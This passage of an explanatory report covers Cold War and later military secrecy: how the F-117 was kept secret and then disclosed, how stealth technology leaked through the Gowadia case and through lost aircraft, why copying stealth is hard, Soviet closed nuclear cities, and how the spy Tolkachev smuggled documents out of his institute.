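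Overholser estimated that the first shape, which Lockheed's engineers nicknamed the Hopeless Diamond, would have a thousandth of the radar echo of the D-21, a Lockheed drone that already reflected very little (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Denys Overholser, Stealth Pioneer Whose Work Led to the F-117, Dies*). The underlying theory had been published in both countries. Lockheed kept secret that someone had applied it to an aircraft, how well it worked, and the many details an engineer would need to repeat it.

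### From a one-dollar contract to special access

In 1974 the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds the military's more speculative research, asked five aircraft companies how small a radar echo would make an aircraft almost undetectable at useful ranges, and whether they could build such an aircraft. Secrecy nearly excluded Lockheed, the eventual winner. DARPA had not asked the company and did not know about its work on the A-12's radar echo, which Lockheed could not mention because the work belonged to the CIA. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Skunk Works Fielded Stealth*, Kelly Johnson had to obtain a letter from the CIA before the company could disclose even limited details.

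DARPA had chosen McDonnell Douglas and Northrop for $100,000 study contracts. It let Lockheed join for $1, which gave the company access to the agency's data. McDonnell Douglas worked out how small an aircraft's radar echo needed to be but could not design one that met the target. Lockheed and Northrop then tested models on poles at a radar range in New Mexico. Lockheed's model reflected less radar energy than the pole holding it, so the company had to build a better one, according to the F-117 Stealth Fighter Association's *Project Harvey*. Bird droppings increased the model's echo by 50 percent, according to AirVectors. Lockheed won the competition in April 1976.

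Security had been light until then. A colleague had once called Overholser at home, on an ordinary telephone line, to tell him to design an invisible aircraft. Rich had the team mark its proposal for two test aircraft "Confidential." Two weeks later, DARPA told them it was now Top Secret with special access required. Only two of Lockheed's engineers had Top Secret clearances from the Department of Defense. The others had clearances from the CIA, and the company had to resolve this before they could continue.

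DARPA handed the project, now called Have Blue, to an Air Force office that specialized in secret work. The House Armed Services Committee's *Leaks of Classified National Defense Information* (1981) dates the formal compartment to 1977 and finds that very few members of Congress, if any, knew about the program.

The first Have Blue aircraft left Burbank in pieces at night in November 1977, aboard a C-5 cargo plane. The C-5's crew did not learn what they had carried until years later, according to Holloman Air Force Base's *December 1st is an historic day for "stealth" fighters*. Have Blue first flew at Groom Lake on December 1. To test it against the radar of a Hawk antiaircraft missile, Lockheed had to let a team of Marines near the plane. In his memoir *Skunk Works*, Rich recalls deceiving them into thinking that the only secret was a black box on board.

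Both aircraft crashed, one in May 1978 and the other in July 1979. Both pilots ejected, and neither accident had anything to do with stealth. On November 16, 1978, before the second crash, the Air Force gave Lockheed the contract to develop the F-117, which first flew on June 18, 1981. The first production aircraft crashed on takeoff in 1982 because of a mix-up in its pitch and yaw controls, and the Lockheed pilot broke a leg. The Air Force declared the F-117 operational in October 1983, when it had ten.

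### Tonopah

The Air Force based the F-117s at Tonopah, a remote airfield in Nevada. New aircraft arrived from Burbank at night in C-5s. The F-117s stayed in hangars during the day, and in the early years work often didn't start until an hour after sunset, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Black Jet* (1990). Crews opened the hangar doors and sent out the aircraft with lights off and radios silent, and mechanics worked by red flashlight. Staff had to use a palm reader to enter the secure area.

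The F-117 unit, the 4450th Tactical Group, claimed to be testing electronics on A-7 attack jets, an older type that the Air Force was retiring. It parked the A-7s outside where people could see them. Pilots also trained on the A-7s, because their cockpits resembled the F-117's, and flew them alongside F-117s. The cover story was harder on the ground crews. Kenneth Cody, a maintenance chief, told people for eight years that he worked on A-7 electronics, which he knew nothing about.

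Even the pilots believed the cover story at first. In the fall of 1980, Major Al Whitley reported to a room at Nellis Air Force Base, near Las Vegas, where a colonel asked if he would like to fly A-7s. He had to answer before leaving the room and could not consult his wife. He did not see a picture of the F-117 until a superior showed him one a few months later, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Secret Doings at Tonopah* (1993). Early on, only one general at Nellis knew the group's real mission, and nobody else at the base outside the group did. Yet Sweetman notes that a British Royal Air Force pilot was in the program while it was still secret.

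Most of the staff lived around Las Vegas. Airliners took them to Tonopah on Monday and brought them home on Friday, and their families knew not to ask where they had been. Mark Dougherty, another pilot, took polygraph tests at the beginning, middle and end of his time there. The press called the aircraft the F-19, the next free number in the Air Force's series, so Dougherty could truthfully deny flying an F-19.

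### The 1980 announcement

Information about stealth had begun to leak before the F-117 first flew. In June 1978 Benjamin Schemmer, the editor of *Armed Forces Journal*, wrote a fairly detailed article about it from unclassified sources, but withheld it at the Pentagon's request. In June 1980 the *Washington Post* reported on a secret bomber invisible to radar, and in August the *Post*, *Aviation Week* and ABC all reported on stealth.

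In his *Statement on Stealth Technology* at a press conference on August 22, 1980, Defense Secretary Harold Brown announced that the United States could build manned and unmanned aircraft that existing air defenses could not intercept, and that it was developing several. He confirmed that test flights had taken place but would not reveal what the aircraft looked like or how they worked.

Brown chose to admit that the program existed and protect the technical details, an approach he called a "firebreak". He told a House subcommittee that he had considered two other responses. One was to say nothing, but he thought that would amount to confirmation and set off a race among reporters for more details. General Richard Ellis, whose Strategic Air Command would have flown a stealth bomber, wanted the Pentagon to discredit the story, but Brown thought deceiving the public was wrong and would not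 work.

The subcommittee, whose chairman belonged to Brown's party, didn't believe him. It concluded that he had made the announcement to help the administration in an election year, and that official confirmation was far more useful to the Soviet Union than rumors. A retired admiral testified that the White House had also planned the leaks. President Carter denied this, and the subcommittee could not establish whether it was true.

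On August 18 William Perry, the Pentagon's research chief, gave Schemmer new information and urged him to publish it by August 21, although Schemmer thought this irresponsible. This supports the subcommittee's suspicion, because an official who only wanted to contain a leak had little reason to hurry a reporter. But Perry's worry was reasonable. He had been briefing more and more officials, members of Congress and contractors, and expected the program's existence to come out within months anyway.

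The CIA judged in 1984 that the Soviet Union had probably stepped up its stealth research in the early 1980s because of American interest. That fits the subcommittee's fears, but the earlier press reports could have had the same effect. The firebreak did protect the F-117. Brown and the newspapers had mostly talked about a bomber, and outsiders did not learn that Lockheed had already spent almost two years developing a fighter.

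### The model kit and the crashes

In 1986 the Testor Corporation, an American hobby company, released a plastic model of an "F-19 stealth fighter". The design was a guess, with smooth curves and tail fins that leaned inward, whereas the F-117 had flat facets and fins that leaned outward. The kit caused alarm in Washington, where Lockheed's missing documents were already a scandal, but the public could learn from it only that informed outsiders expected a small stealth aircraft with hidden engines.

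On the night of July 11, 1986, an F-117 crashed near Bakersfield, California, killing the pilot. Officials declared the site a national security area, armed guards kept outsiders away, and the Air Force refused to say what type of plane it was or where it had come from. Reporters took the refusal as a sign that they had found something important. The Washington Post soon reported that about 50 stealth aircraft were ready for combat, roughly twice the real number, and the Sacramento Bee described the buildings at Tonopah. The aircraft's appearance and performance were still secret.

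A second F-117 pilot died in Nevada in October 1987. Shortly afterward an A-7 crashed, and reporters found that its pilot belonged to the same unit as the man killed in 1986. By then the 4450th apparently had the only A-7s left in the active Air Force. Experts publicly guessed that stealth pilots, who could fly their own planes only at night, used the A-7s to practice in daylight. The A-7s, a good cover when they were common, now helped to identify the unit.

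### What the secrecy cost the mission

Every week the pilots had to switch to working at night, then back to days for a weekend with their families. Dougherty remembered playing basketball at midnight on Mondays to stay awake. Commanders scheduled only one flight per pilot on Monday nights because they could not be sure how well anyone had rested. For the rest of the week, the pilots slept in locked dormitories with blacked-out windows.

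Investigators blamed both fatal crashes mainly on spatial disorientation, in which a pilot loses track of which way is up. According to All-Aero's *Lockheed F-117 Nighthawk* (2025), there was little or no moonlight on either night, and the cockpit's layout also contributed. These findings don't prove that fatigue killed the pilots. But because of the secrecy rules, they flew an unfamiliar single-seat aircraft only in the dark, and the first of them had no simulator. Even so, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 1990 that three crashes in nine years was one of the best safety records in the Air Force.

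Secrecy also limited the F-117's usefulness. Planners who did not know it existed could not include it in war plans, and other squadrons could not practice with it. In April 1986 the Air Force nearly used F-117s to bomb Libya, but Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger was reluctant to reveal them, and other aircraft made the attack.

Intelligence analysts also lacked information. Their 1985 Top Secret estimate of how the Soviet Union might react to American stealth aircraft took its drawing of one from *Aviation Week*, which had guessed at the design and got it badly wrong. Richelson takes this as a sign that the Air Force may have kept its stealth data from the analysts.

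### Why the Air Force went public

By 1988 the Air Force wanted to fly the F-117 in daylight and train with other units, which it could not do in secret. That was the Pentagon's main public reason for disclosure, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Stealth Jet Unveiled; It's Been Flying 5 Years* (1988). Officials also cited the coming public display of the B-2. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that the Pentagon could no longer justify the cost of hiding a program that so many people were already discussing.

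The Pentagon planned to announce the F-117 in October 1988, shortly before the November election. Senator Chic Hecht of Nevada, a Republican in a close race, had scheduled a press conference for the same time to show photographs of the aircraft. The Pentagon dropped the plan after protests, including objections from some in the Air Force, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Protests Shelve Stealth Fighter Briefing*. Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci waited until after the election.

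On November 10 the Pentagon released a photograph of the aircraft and confirmed its name, maker, base and numbers. Lockheed had delivered 52 of the 59 on order. Officials would not give the cost, size, speed, materials or combat role. They chose a photograph whose angle hid some of the shape, and the full outline became public five months later, when *Aviation Week* printed a long-distance picture, according to Aviation Week's *From The Archives*. Daytime flights began within about a month of the announcement.

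The Air Force continued to protect the details that made the aircraft hard to detect. During the 1991 war against Iraq, F-117s flew about 1,300 missions without damage. In 1999, a Yugoslav missile unit became the first to shoot one down.

### Cost and schedule

In 1990, the Air Force put the program's final cost at $6.56 billion: nearly $2 billion for development, $4.27 billion for procurement and $295 million for construction. Its figure of $42.6 million per aircraft covers only part of this. Dividing the total cost by 59 aircraft gives about $111 million each.

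The F-117 first flew 31 months after Lockheed got the go-ahead and became operational in about five years, when a decade or more was common. After the program became public, officials presented it as a model of how to buy weapons. But the Air Force later told a Senate subcommittee that development costs had risen by 53 percent and that the schedule had slipped by almost a year after two test aircraft crashed, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 1992.

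Secrecy probably saved time in some ways. Alan Brown, Lockheed's first program manager, dealt with an Air Force team of only six officers and left most of the contracting paperwork to a colleague. But Lockheed also saved time by borrowing parts, including engines from the Navy's F/A-18, flight-control computers from the F-16, the navigation system from the B-52 and brakes from a business jet. It started production before testing was complete, so the aircraft differed from one another, and pilots wanted to know which one they would fly. Lockheed was still finishing reports on the original flight tests in 1992.

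Secrecy slowed the work because each worker needed a Secret clearance, which took several months, and the workforce grew from about 75 to a few thousand. New workers waited for their clearances in a large shop called "the icebox", making parts that gave no hint of what the aircraft was. Rich said the clearance problem "held us back", and the Air Force listed it among the program's difficulties in its report to the Senate.

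## How did stealth technology get out?

The photograph that the Pentagon released in 1988 showed roughly what a stealth aircraft looked like, but nobody could have built one from it. Copying a secret weapon takes several kinds of knowledge. The most basic is that the weapon is possible, which Harold Brown revealed in 1980. The aircraft's shape suggests how its designers solved the problem, and a laboratory with a piece of the skin can find out what it contains. Building and maintaining the aircraft takes far more knowledge, such as how to apply the coating evenly and how to repair it. Much of this exists only in the experience of the people who do the work.

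Between 1999 and 2011 the United States lost parts of three stealth aircraft in foreign countries, and an engineer from the B-2 program sold his expertise to China.

### Noshir Gowadia

Gowadia worked at Northrop from about 1968 to 1986 and helped develop the B-2's engine installation and stealth features. He then did classified work as a contractor until he lost his clearance in 1997, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Hawaii Man Sentenced to 32 Years in Prison for Providing Defense Information*. He specialized in hiding an aircraft's heat from heat-seeking missiles, which can lock on only when enough heat reaches their sensors. Because the heat travels only from the aircraft to the missile, while a radar signal travels out and back, cutting the heat to a quarter halves the lock-on range in clear air, but halving a radar's range requires cutting the echo to a sixteenth.

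After leaving Northrop, Gowadia set up a consulting firm and marketed his own heat-suppression system. According to the appeal judge in *United States v. Noshir Gowadia* (McKeown, 2014), Gowadia wrote to a Swiss defense ministry official in October 2002, describing how he had reduced the B-2's heat and offering to do the same for Swiss helicopters. He sent similar messages to people at defense contractors in Germany and Israel. All three messages contained Top Secret information.

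He made six trips to China between 2003 and 2005, often without a visa or a stamp in his passport. There he designed an exhaust nozzle that would make a Chinese cruise missile harder for heat-seeking missiles to find, helped test it and analyzed the results. He also gave China a prediction of how the cruise missile would fare against an American air-to-air missile. China paid him at least $110,000.

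Customs officers found the first important evidence in a shipping container sent from Singapore to Honolulu, with Gowadia listed as both sender and recipient. An x-ray revealed an 18-inch stack of papers, some of them about the B-2. Agents searched him at an airport in April 2004 and copied his laptop when he came home, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii's *Order Denying Motion to Vacate, Set Aside, or Correct a Sentence* (2015). According to an FBI affidavit, a document he had attached to two emails seeking business contained "Secret/Special Access Required" material. The Air Force Office of Special Investigations' *OSI PJ key in Noshir Gowadia espionage case* adds that his aggressive marketing had attracted suspicion.

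Agents interviewed Gowadia on nine days in October 2005, and he wrote about seventy pages of notes for them. He admitted giving China technical knowledge he had gained on systems like the B-2, and described his activities as "espionage and treason". At his trial the defense argued that he had given China only unclassified information, according to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser's *Former B-2 engineer gets 32 years for selling secrets to China* (2011). In August 2010 the jury convicted him on 14 counts and acquitted him on three, two of which concerned a July 2003 presentation on exhaust systems. The judge sentenced him to 32 years, and his later challenges failed.

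The evidence of what he handed over is therefore strong, but the verdict is narrower than headlines about him selling B-2 secrets to China suggested. He was convicted of disclosing the B-2's heat data in messages to Switzerland, Germany and Israel. His convictions for passing secrets to China concern the missile nozzle and his analysis of it. The trial didn't establish whether China ever put the nozzle into service, and the U.S. attorney said the full damage "may never be known".

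Still, Gowadia gave China more than a stolen drawing could have, because an engineer with decades of experience designed a part, studied the test data and assessed a revised version. Another engineer, Chenguang Gong, later took such knowledge from a contractor in southern California where he had worked. He received 46 months in prison for stealing trade secrets that included technology to help American fighters detect and evade heat-seeking missiles, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Bay Area Man Sentenced to Nearly 4 Years in Prison*.

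### The F-117 in Serbia

A missile brought down an F-117 on March 27, 1999, scattering wreckage over farmland. Local people carried off pieces, some as large as small cars. The United States rescued the pilot but could not guard the wreck the way it had guarded the one in California in 1986.

The best-known account of what happened to the F-117 wreckage comes from interviews that the Associated Press (2011) published almost twelve years after the crash, shortly after China's J-20 stealth fighter first flew. Admiral Davor Domazet-Lošo, Croatia's military chief of staff during the war, said Croatian intelligence had reported Chinese agents crossing the area and buying parts from farmers. A senior Serbian military official confirmed that some pieces reached foreign military attachés, but the article does not say which countries they represented. Zoran Kusovac, a military consultant, said Serbia's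 government routinely shared captured Western equipment with China and Russia, and that both badly wanted the F-117.

The deputy director of Belgrade's aviation museum, which displays the left wing, the canopy and the pilot's helmet, gave a different account. He said Chinese, Russian and American delegations had visited and none had shown any interest in taking a part. That is weak evidence against the story, since a government that already had samples would have no reason to ask a museum for more. China and Russia probably did examine some of the wreckage, but the admiral was recalling intelligence reports, and no witness identified a particular part that had reached a foreign laboratory.

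The F-117's shape was already public, so a wreck was useful mainly for its coating and the honeycomb structures in the wing edges, which do not reflect radar. Kusovac thought the coating would have helped China considerably. *Chinese Spies May Have Taken F-117 Wreckage* (2011) reported doubts about the technology's value, because it was by then about 30 years old and the much better F-22 and F-35 were already in development when the F-117 was shot down.

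The J-20 is weak evidence that China copied the F-117. China began work on a fighter of this type in the late 1990s, around the time of the shootdown, and the J-20 looks much more like an F-22. The F-117 wreckage may have helped China with materials, but the whole design cannot have come from it.

### The helicopter in Pakistan

In May 2011 a helicopter carrying Navy SEALs clipped a wall and crash-landed at Osama bin Laden's compound in Abbottabad. According to ABC News' *Pakistan Likely Allowed China Access to Secret U.S. Helicopter* (2011), the SEALs tried to destroy it, starting with hammers. Photographs of the surviving tail soon appeared online and showed people outside the program that the United States had a stealthy version of the Black Hawk, a common transport helicopter.

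That August the Financial Times reported that Pakistan had let Chinese engineers photograph the wreck and take samples. The New York Times said that Pakistan's intelligence service had "probably" let them examine it. KUNC (2011) reported that a senior Pakistani official denied giving China access and that China declined to comment. DW's *'stealth' technology* (2011) reported that the CIA had asked Pakistan not to give anyone access.

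The suspicion rested partly on intercepted conversations in which Pakistani officials discussed inviting the Chinese to the site, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *China May Have Examined Helo Wreckage after bin Laden Raid*. The conversations are evidence that the officials intended to invite the Chinese, but American officials said they had no "definitive proof" that a visit took place. Dawn counted more than a dozen American news outlets that had interviewed officials about the suspicion, but those officials were anonymous and may all have been describing the same intelligence, so the number of reports adds little to the evidence.

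Pakistan returned the wreckage to the United States. If Chinese engineers did see it first, they could have measured the tail and analyzed its coating. They would have learned much less about the rest of the helicopter, which the SEALs had burned.

### The RQ-170 and its copies

Iran's capture of an RQ-170 in December 2011 is much easier to prove, because Iran showed the largely intact aircraft on television and President Obama said he had asked for it back. The RQ-170 is a small flying-wing reconnaissance drone from Lockheed's Skunk Works. The Air Force had admitted in 2009 that it existed but said little more.

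How Iran got the drone is less certain. An Iranian engineer told the Christian Science Monitor that Iran had fed it false satellite-navigation signals. American officials at first said its operators had simply lost control of it, and The Aviationist (2026) notes that it may have malfunctioned and come down in Iran by chance. The cause matters to the Air Force because a drone that an enemy can divert needs a new navigation system.

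American officials had said that onboard safeguards would prevent data theft, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of War Sciences. But in February 2013 Iran released video that the drone had recorded while operating from Kandahar, Afghanistan, so the safeguards had failed to protect at least some of its data.

Iran unveiled a full-sized copy, the Shahed-171 Simorgh, in May 2014 and a smaller armed version, the Shahed-191 Saeqeh, in October 2016. Other versions are 40 or 60 percent of the original's size. A 2023 promotional video showed workers lifting drone bodies out of molds, as well as jet-powered and propeller-driven versions.

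Iran's copies of the RQ-170 reproduce its shape far more convincingly than its stealth. Their bodies may be fiberglass, which radar waves can pass through to reach the engine and electronics inside, and a spinning propeller usually produces its own radar echo. TWZ's *Iran Unveils Fleet of Combat Drones, Claims They're Copies of Captured RQ-170* called it unlikely that Iran had faithfully reproduced even a significant part of the aircraft. It also called Russian and Chinese access to the original "all but certain", which is a plausible judgment rather than a record of a documented visit. The Washington Institute suggested that Iran displayed its drones beside captured foreign ones partly to hide the shortcomings of its own.

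A drone can be useful without being stealthy, though. Iran's video showed the copies hitting ground targets, which some sources identified as Islamic State positions in Syria and Iraq. In April 2026, during its war with Iran, the United States published video of a strike on what appeared to be one of the copies on the ground, although it may have been a decoy.

The original RQ-170 also stayed in service after the capture. Leaked Pentagon documents recorded nine RQ-170 missions over the Black Sea between September 2022 and early 2023. Two units are still known to operate the drone, according to Trevithick (2026), in *New Details About Secretive RQ-170 Sentinel Drone Squadron Shared With New Award*. Fifteen years after a hostile government took one apart, the Air Force evidently still considers the drone useful, at least in some places.

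### Why combat exposes what development hides

All three aircraft came down in territory the United States did not control. The F-117 was tested over a closed range at home, but combat missions took the same hardware within reach of people who wanted to examine it. Keeping the F-117 out of the 1986 raid on Libya avoided that risk, but the military could not use the aircraft in war without accepting it.

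A crew can sometimes keep stealth technology out of enemy hands by landing a damaged aircraft at a friendly base. In March 2026 an F-35 stealth fighter made an emergency landing at an American base in the Middle East after being hit by what was thought to be Iranian fire, according to the Washington Examiner's *American F-35 fighter makes emergency landing at US base in Middle East* (2026). Press TV, Iran's state broadcaster, later reported in *Pentagon finally admits Iran struck US F-35 fighter jet* (2026) that the Pentagon's inspector general had confirmed Iranian fire was the cause. Because the pilot landed safely, Iran did not get a wreck like the one in Serbia.

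Shipping errors can also expose stealth hardware. In September 2026, news emerged that a shipment of unserviceable F-35 parts, including a canopy, had gone through Hong Kong by mistake. *F-35 Canopy And Weapons Bay Door Loss To China* (Newdick and Rogoway, 2026) described a "real possibility" that China now had major F-35 components. *Why An F-35 Canopy Ending Up In China Is Still A Big Deal* (Cenciotti, 2026) argued that a canopy would not reveal all the aircraft's secrets, but that its radar-absorbing coating and construction could still be valuable. Unlike the Serbian wreck, these parts come from a fighter that the United States and many of its allies still depend on.

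### Could anyone build a stealth aircraft from this?

The table sorts the four older losses by the kind of knowledge a foreign government could have gained.

| | That it exists | Its shape | Its materials | How to build it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gowadia | Already public | Already public | No sample known | Yes, for one exhaust nozzle |
| F-117 | Already public | Already public | Probably | No |
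| Helicopter | Revealed to everyone | Revealed for the tail | Suspected | No |
| RQ-170 | Already public | In full detail | Yes | Little |

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that weapons have become so complex that stealing a design no longer saves a rival much time. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 by the 2010s. The F-35 needs 5.6 million lines of software, compared with 1,000 for the F-4 of 1958.

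To use a stolen design, a country needs suitable factories, test ranges and specialists. With help from an American spy ring, the Soviet Union learned how the U.S. Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but it needed more accurate milling machines than its own to make similar ones.

Much of the necessary knowledge is also "tacit", meaning that people learn it through practice and cannot fully write it down. Three loose screws whose heads stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can spoil an aircraft's stealth, and an engineer examining a crumpled panel from Serbia would have trouble telling how carefully its screws had been tightened. The knowledge is also spread across many people. About 50 engineers designed the F-117, but more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a defector can reveal only a small part of it. Gowadia, for example, sold information about exhausts, the part he understood.

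Gilli and Gilli's most persuasive evidence is that the United States has had trouble recreating its own military technology. In the 1990s and again in 2005, it failed to reproduce Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads. There were few records of how workers had made it in the 1980s, and almost all the experts had left. Success took ten years and more than $90 million. A 2017 study estimated that restarting F-22 production, which had stopped in 2011, would cost $10 billion. That case is less clear, because the estimate also covers things like tools and suppliers.

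Gilli and Gilli's main test is China's attempt to match the F-22. Chinese hackers took about 50 terabytes of data from Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011, including designs of American stealth fighters. Yet China needed about 20 years to bring the J-20 into service, in 2017. Even then, the aircraft had underpowered engines and, in their judgment, features on its sides and rear that made it much easier to detect. Germany, by contrast, matched Britain's revolutionary battleship *Dreadnought* within three to five years after it appeared in 1906.

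Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Gilli and Gilli put China's saving on each aircraft at only 14 to 20 percent, but the prices they give, $100 million to $120 million for a J-20 and $143 million for an F-22, imply 16 to 30 percent. The political scientist Robert Farley objected to the historical comparison in The Diplomat (2019). He argued that *Dreadnought* combined existing technologies, whereas stealth required new research. He thought precision-guided weapons were a better modern parallel, and China seemed to have mastered those better than stealth. He also pointed out that Gilli and Gilli had left out legal barriers such as export controls, which may explain part of China's delay.

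*China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) argues that a fighter needs near perfection in every system. Even a 0.1 percent chance of engine failure is too high when the aircraft has only one engine. This is a good defense of the article's argument about fighters, but it also suggests that Gowadia did more harm than the wreck in Serbia. He was helping engineers with a cruise missile, most of which they already knew how to build. The missile flies only once and does not need years of maintenance.

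Gilli and Gilli also studied only imitation. A country can use a captured part to improve its defenses without building anything similar. If its engineers know which radar frequencies a coating absorbs best, they can try other frequencies. With the B-2 lock-on data that Gowadia sent abroad, an air force would know how close its heat-seeking missiles had to get, even if it could never build a bomber. A slow Chinese fighter program therefore doesn't prove that the losses were harmless.

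A rival that gets the information may still misinterpret it. According to Peck (2026) in *China studied US stealth aircraft*, an Air Force researcher found that China's assessments of American stealth "diverge from technical reality and operational practice". China's aircraft designers may know more than the people who wrote those assessments.

Since Gilli and Gilli wrote, China has built prototypes of two new fighters, which appeared in photographs in late December 2024. The Lowy Institute expects them to outperform the F-35. If they do, China will have gone from old Soviet designs to some of the world's most advanced fighters in about three decades, much faster than Gilli and Gilli's account suggests. But the photographs show only the prototypes' shape, which is not enough to judge how small their radar echo is or how reliably their engines run.

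## What did the Soviet Union gain and lose by isolating its weapons work?

American special access programs restrict information but usually let people live where they like and go home at night. Most of the F-117's staff spent their weekends around Las Vegas. The Soviet Union restricted information and also put its nuclear weapons work inside fenced towns, along with the workers' families, schools and shops. The United States had done the same at Los Alamos during World War II but opened that town's gates in 1957, while Russia still has dozens of closed cities.

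### Cities behind the fence

In 1946 the Soviet government chose Sarov, a small monastery town more than 200 miles east of Moscow, for its first nuclear weapons laboratory. It fenced the town in and took it off the map. For much of the Cold War officials called it Arzamas-16, although Arzamas was a different town to the north. Such names came from post office box numbers in nearby open cities, according to the Belfer Center's *Retooling Russia's Nuclear Cities*. Residents were told to name the nearest big city as their home, according to *ZATO* (Novikov, 2016), so someone from Krasnoyarsk-26 would claim to be from Krasnoyarsk.

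Prisoners from the Gulag, Stalin's system of labor camps, did much of the building. Guards and barbed wire surrounded the finished cities, and nobody could enter or leave without permission, according to the Nuclear Museum. The International Reporting Project says residents could not leave to visit their families and foreigners could not enter. The rules on leaving were strictest in the early years. In return, residents had better housing, food and health care than other Soviet citizens.

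The Soviet Union designed and made nuclear weapons in ten closed cities. The table gives U.S. Department of Energy figures from October 2000, as reproduced in *Conversion Challenges in Russian Nuclear Cities* (Rumyantsev and Kholodov, 2003).

| City | Soviet name | Main work | Residents | Nuclear workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sarov | Arzamas-16 | Weapons design, warheads | 83,000 | 21,500 |
| Snezhinsk | Chelyabinsk-70 | Weapons design | 48,000 | 9,500 |
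| Zarechny | Penza-19 | Warheads | 64,000 | 10,000 |
| Lesnoy | Sverdlovsk-45 | Warheads | 58,000 | 10,000 |
| Trekhgorny | Zlatoust-36 | Warheads | 33,000 | 6,400 |
| Ozersk | Chelyabinsk-65 | Plutonium or uranium | 88,000 | 12,000 |
| Seversk | Tomsk-7 | Plutonium or uranium | 119,000 | 15,000 |
| Zheleznogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-26 | Plutonium or uranium | 100,000 | 8,300 |
| Zelenogorsk | Krasnoyarsk-45 | Plutonium or uranium | 67,000 | 10,000 |
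| Novouralsk | Sverdlovsk-44 | Plutonium or uranium | 96,000 | 15,000 |
| Total | | | 756,000 | 117,700 |

In 2001, Russia's atomic energy ministry reported about 760,000 residents and 122,000 workers in its closed nuclear cities, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2001). That is more than five other residents for every nuclear worker. Other closed cities served the navy and the missile forces.

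Historians disagree about where the model for the closed cities came from. Siddiqi (2021), in *Atomized urbanism*, argues that the cities took their physical isolation and coded language from the Gulag. Kate Brown called the closed nuclear city "made in America" in the title of a 2011 article, and her book *Plutopia* (2013) compares Ozersk with Richland, the plutonium town in Washington state. Both influences are plausible, because the Americans built such towns first and Soviet camp labor built the Soviet ones. David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) gives more weight to the physicists, who remained unusually free to argue about science while Stalin's security chief, Lavrenty Beria, ran the project. Siddiqi calls the book excellent but says Holloway missed important details because he lacked access to the archival documents. However, orders about passes and prisoners can't settle how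 freely the physicists argued.

### Numbered bureaus and prison bureaus

Much Soviet weapons work took place in ordinary cities, in secret design bureaus and institutes known as "mailboxes" because a box number was often their only public address. The government also kept the designers' identities secret. Most Soviet citizens learned the name of Sergei Korolev, who built the rocket that launched Sputnik, only when he died in 1966.

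Under Stalin, the security police also ran design bureaus staffed by prisoners. They arrested Andrei Tupolev, the country's leading aircraft designer, in 1937 and put him to work in one, where his team designed the Tu-2 bomber. Korolev joined him there after months in a gold-mining camp. A prison bureau offered better food than the camps and some hope of release. Confinement also kept the engineers from talking about their work to outsiders. Tupolev had designed successful aircraft before his arrest, so the Tu-2 is poor evidence that isolation produces good ones.

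### The First Department

In March 1948 the government ordered every enterprise to set up a secret department, later usually called the First Department. Each department answered to the enterprise's director but dealt directly with the security ministry that became the KGB. It watched over the whole workplace, even if most of the work there was civilian, whereas the security officer in a special access program protects one program.

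Siddiqi (2023), in *The materiality of secrets*, argues that these departments concentrated on controlling paper and rooms. The 1948 rules required barred windows, a separate typing pool for secret work, and the handing in of even the typewriters' backing sheets at the end of the day. When photocopiers arrived in the late 1970s, staff sealed them over national holidays to stop anyone from sneaking in to copy anti-Soviet leaflets. In the 1980s they sealed the printers too, but for a time ignored the new desktop computers, which neither used nor produced paper.

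The censors' list of forbidden topics ran to 183 pages by 1987 and was itself secret. People who could not consult it tended to assume that it banned more than it did.

### What isolation achieved

Isolation helped the Soviet Union keep its weapons experts. Specialists in the closed cities had good pay by Soviet standards, few chances to move and almost no chance to travel abroad, and no leading Soviet bomb designer is known to have defected. A designer from Arzamas-16 could not have made six trips to China, as the B-2 engineer Gowadia did after leaving Northrop. The closed cities were only part of the reason, because the Soviet Union stopped nearly all its citizens from leaving freely.

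Some of this control survived the Soviet Union. According to Rumyantsev and Kholodov, a commission still decided in 2003 how long each specialist in a closed city had to wait before traveling abroad. But they warned that people who moved away could evade this control by obtaining a passport illegally or leaving through a neighboring country that did not require one.

The cities also stayed off public maps until 1992, as GAO notes. The omission hid them from Soviet citizens for much longer than from the CIA. A reactor complex is hard to hide from above, and a U-2 photographed the one near Tomsk in 1957. Pictures from planes and satellites could help analysts locate a plant and estimate its output, but they revealed much less about what the designers were working on, so the United States needed a source inside to learn that.

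### How Adolf Tolkachev took the documents home

Tolkachev designed radar systems at an institute in Moscow and lived about 400 meters from the American embassy. He had a top secret clearance and a 40 percent "secrecy bonus" on top of his salary. He hated the Soviet system, partly because Stalin's government had executed his wife's mother and sent her father to a labor camp.

Tolkachev approached the CIA's Moscow chief in January 1977 and kept trying for more than a year, according to *Tolkachev, A Worthy Successor to Penkovsky* (Royden, 2003), a CIA officer's account based on the agency's files. CIA headquarters suspected a KGB trap and repeatedly refused to answer. Tolkachev first met a CIA officer in person on New Year's Day 1979.

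The institute's library let staff borrow any number of secret documents as long as they returned them the same day. Tolkachev hid them under his coat and walked out at lunchtime. At home, while his wife was at work and his son at school, he photographed them with a camera clamped to the back of a chair.

In December 1979 the institute began making borrowers leave their building passes at the library. Nobody could leave the building without a pass, so Tolkachev could not take documents out and had to photograph them in the men's toilet with a miniature camera. The institute dropped the rule after about two months because staff complained. Most of them were women who needed to shop at lunchtime, when the library was closed and they could not get their passes back. In June 1980 Tolkachev handed over almost 200 rolls of film at a single meeting, which would be about 7,000 photographs at 36 frames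 a roll.

The rule returned in November 1981. Tolkachev sometimes borrowed a document, then asked for his pass back with the excuse that his boss was reading the document. The CIA also forged a pass for him, but took about a year to match the color of the cover. Soon after he first used the forgery, the institute introduced a new kind of pass that made it useless.

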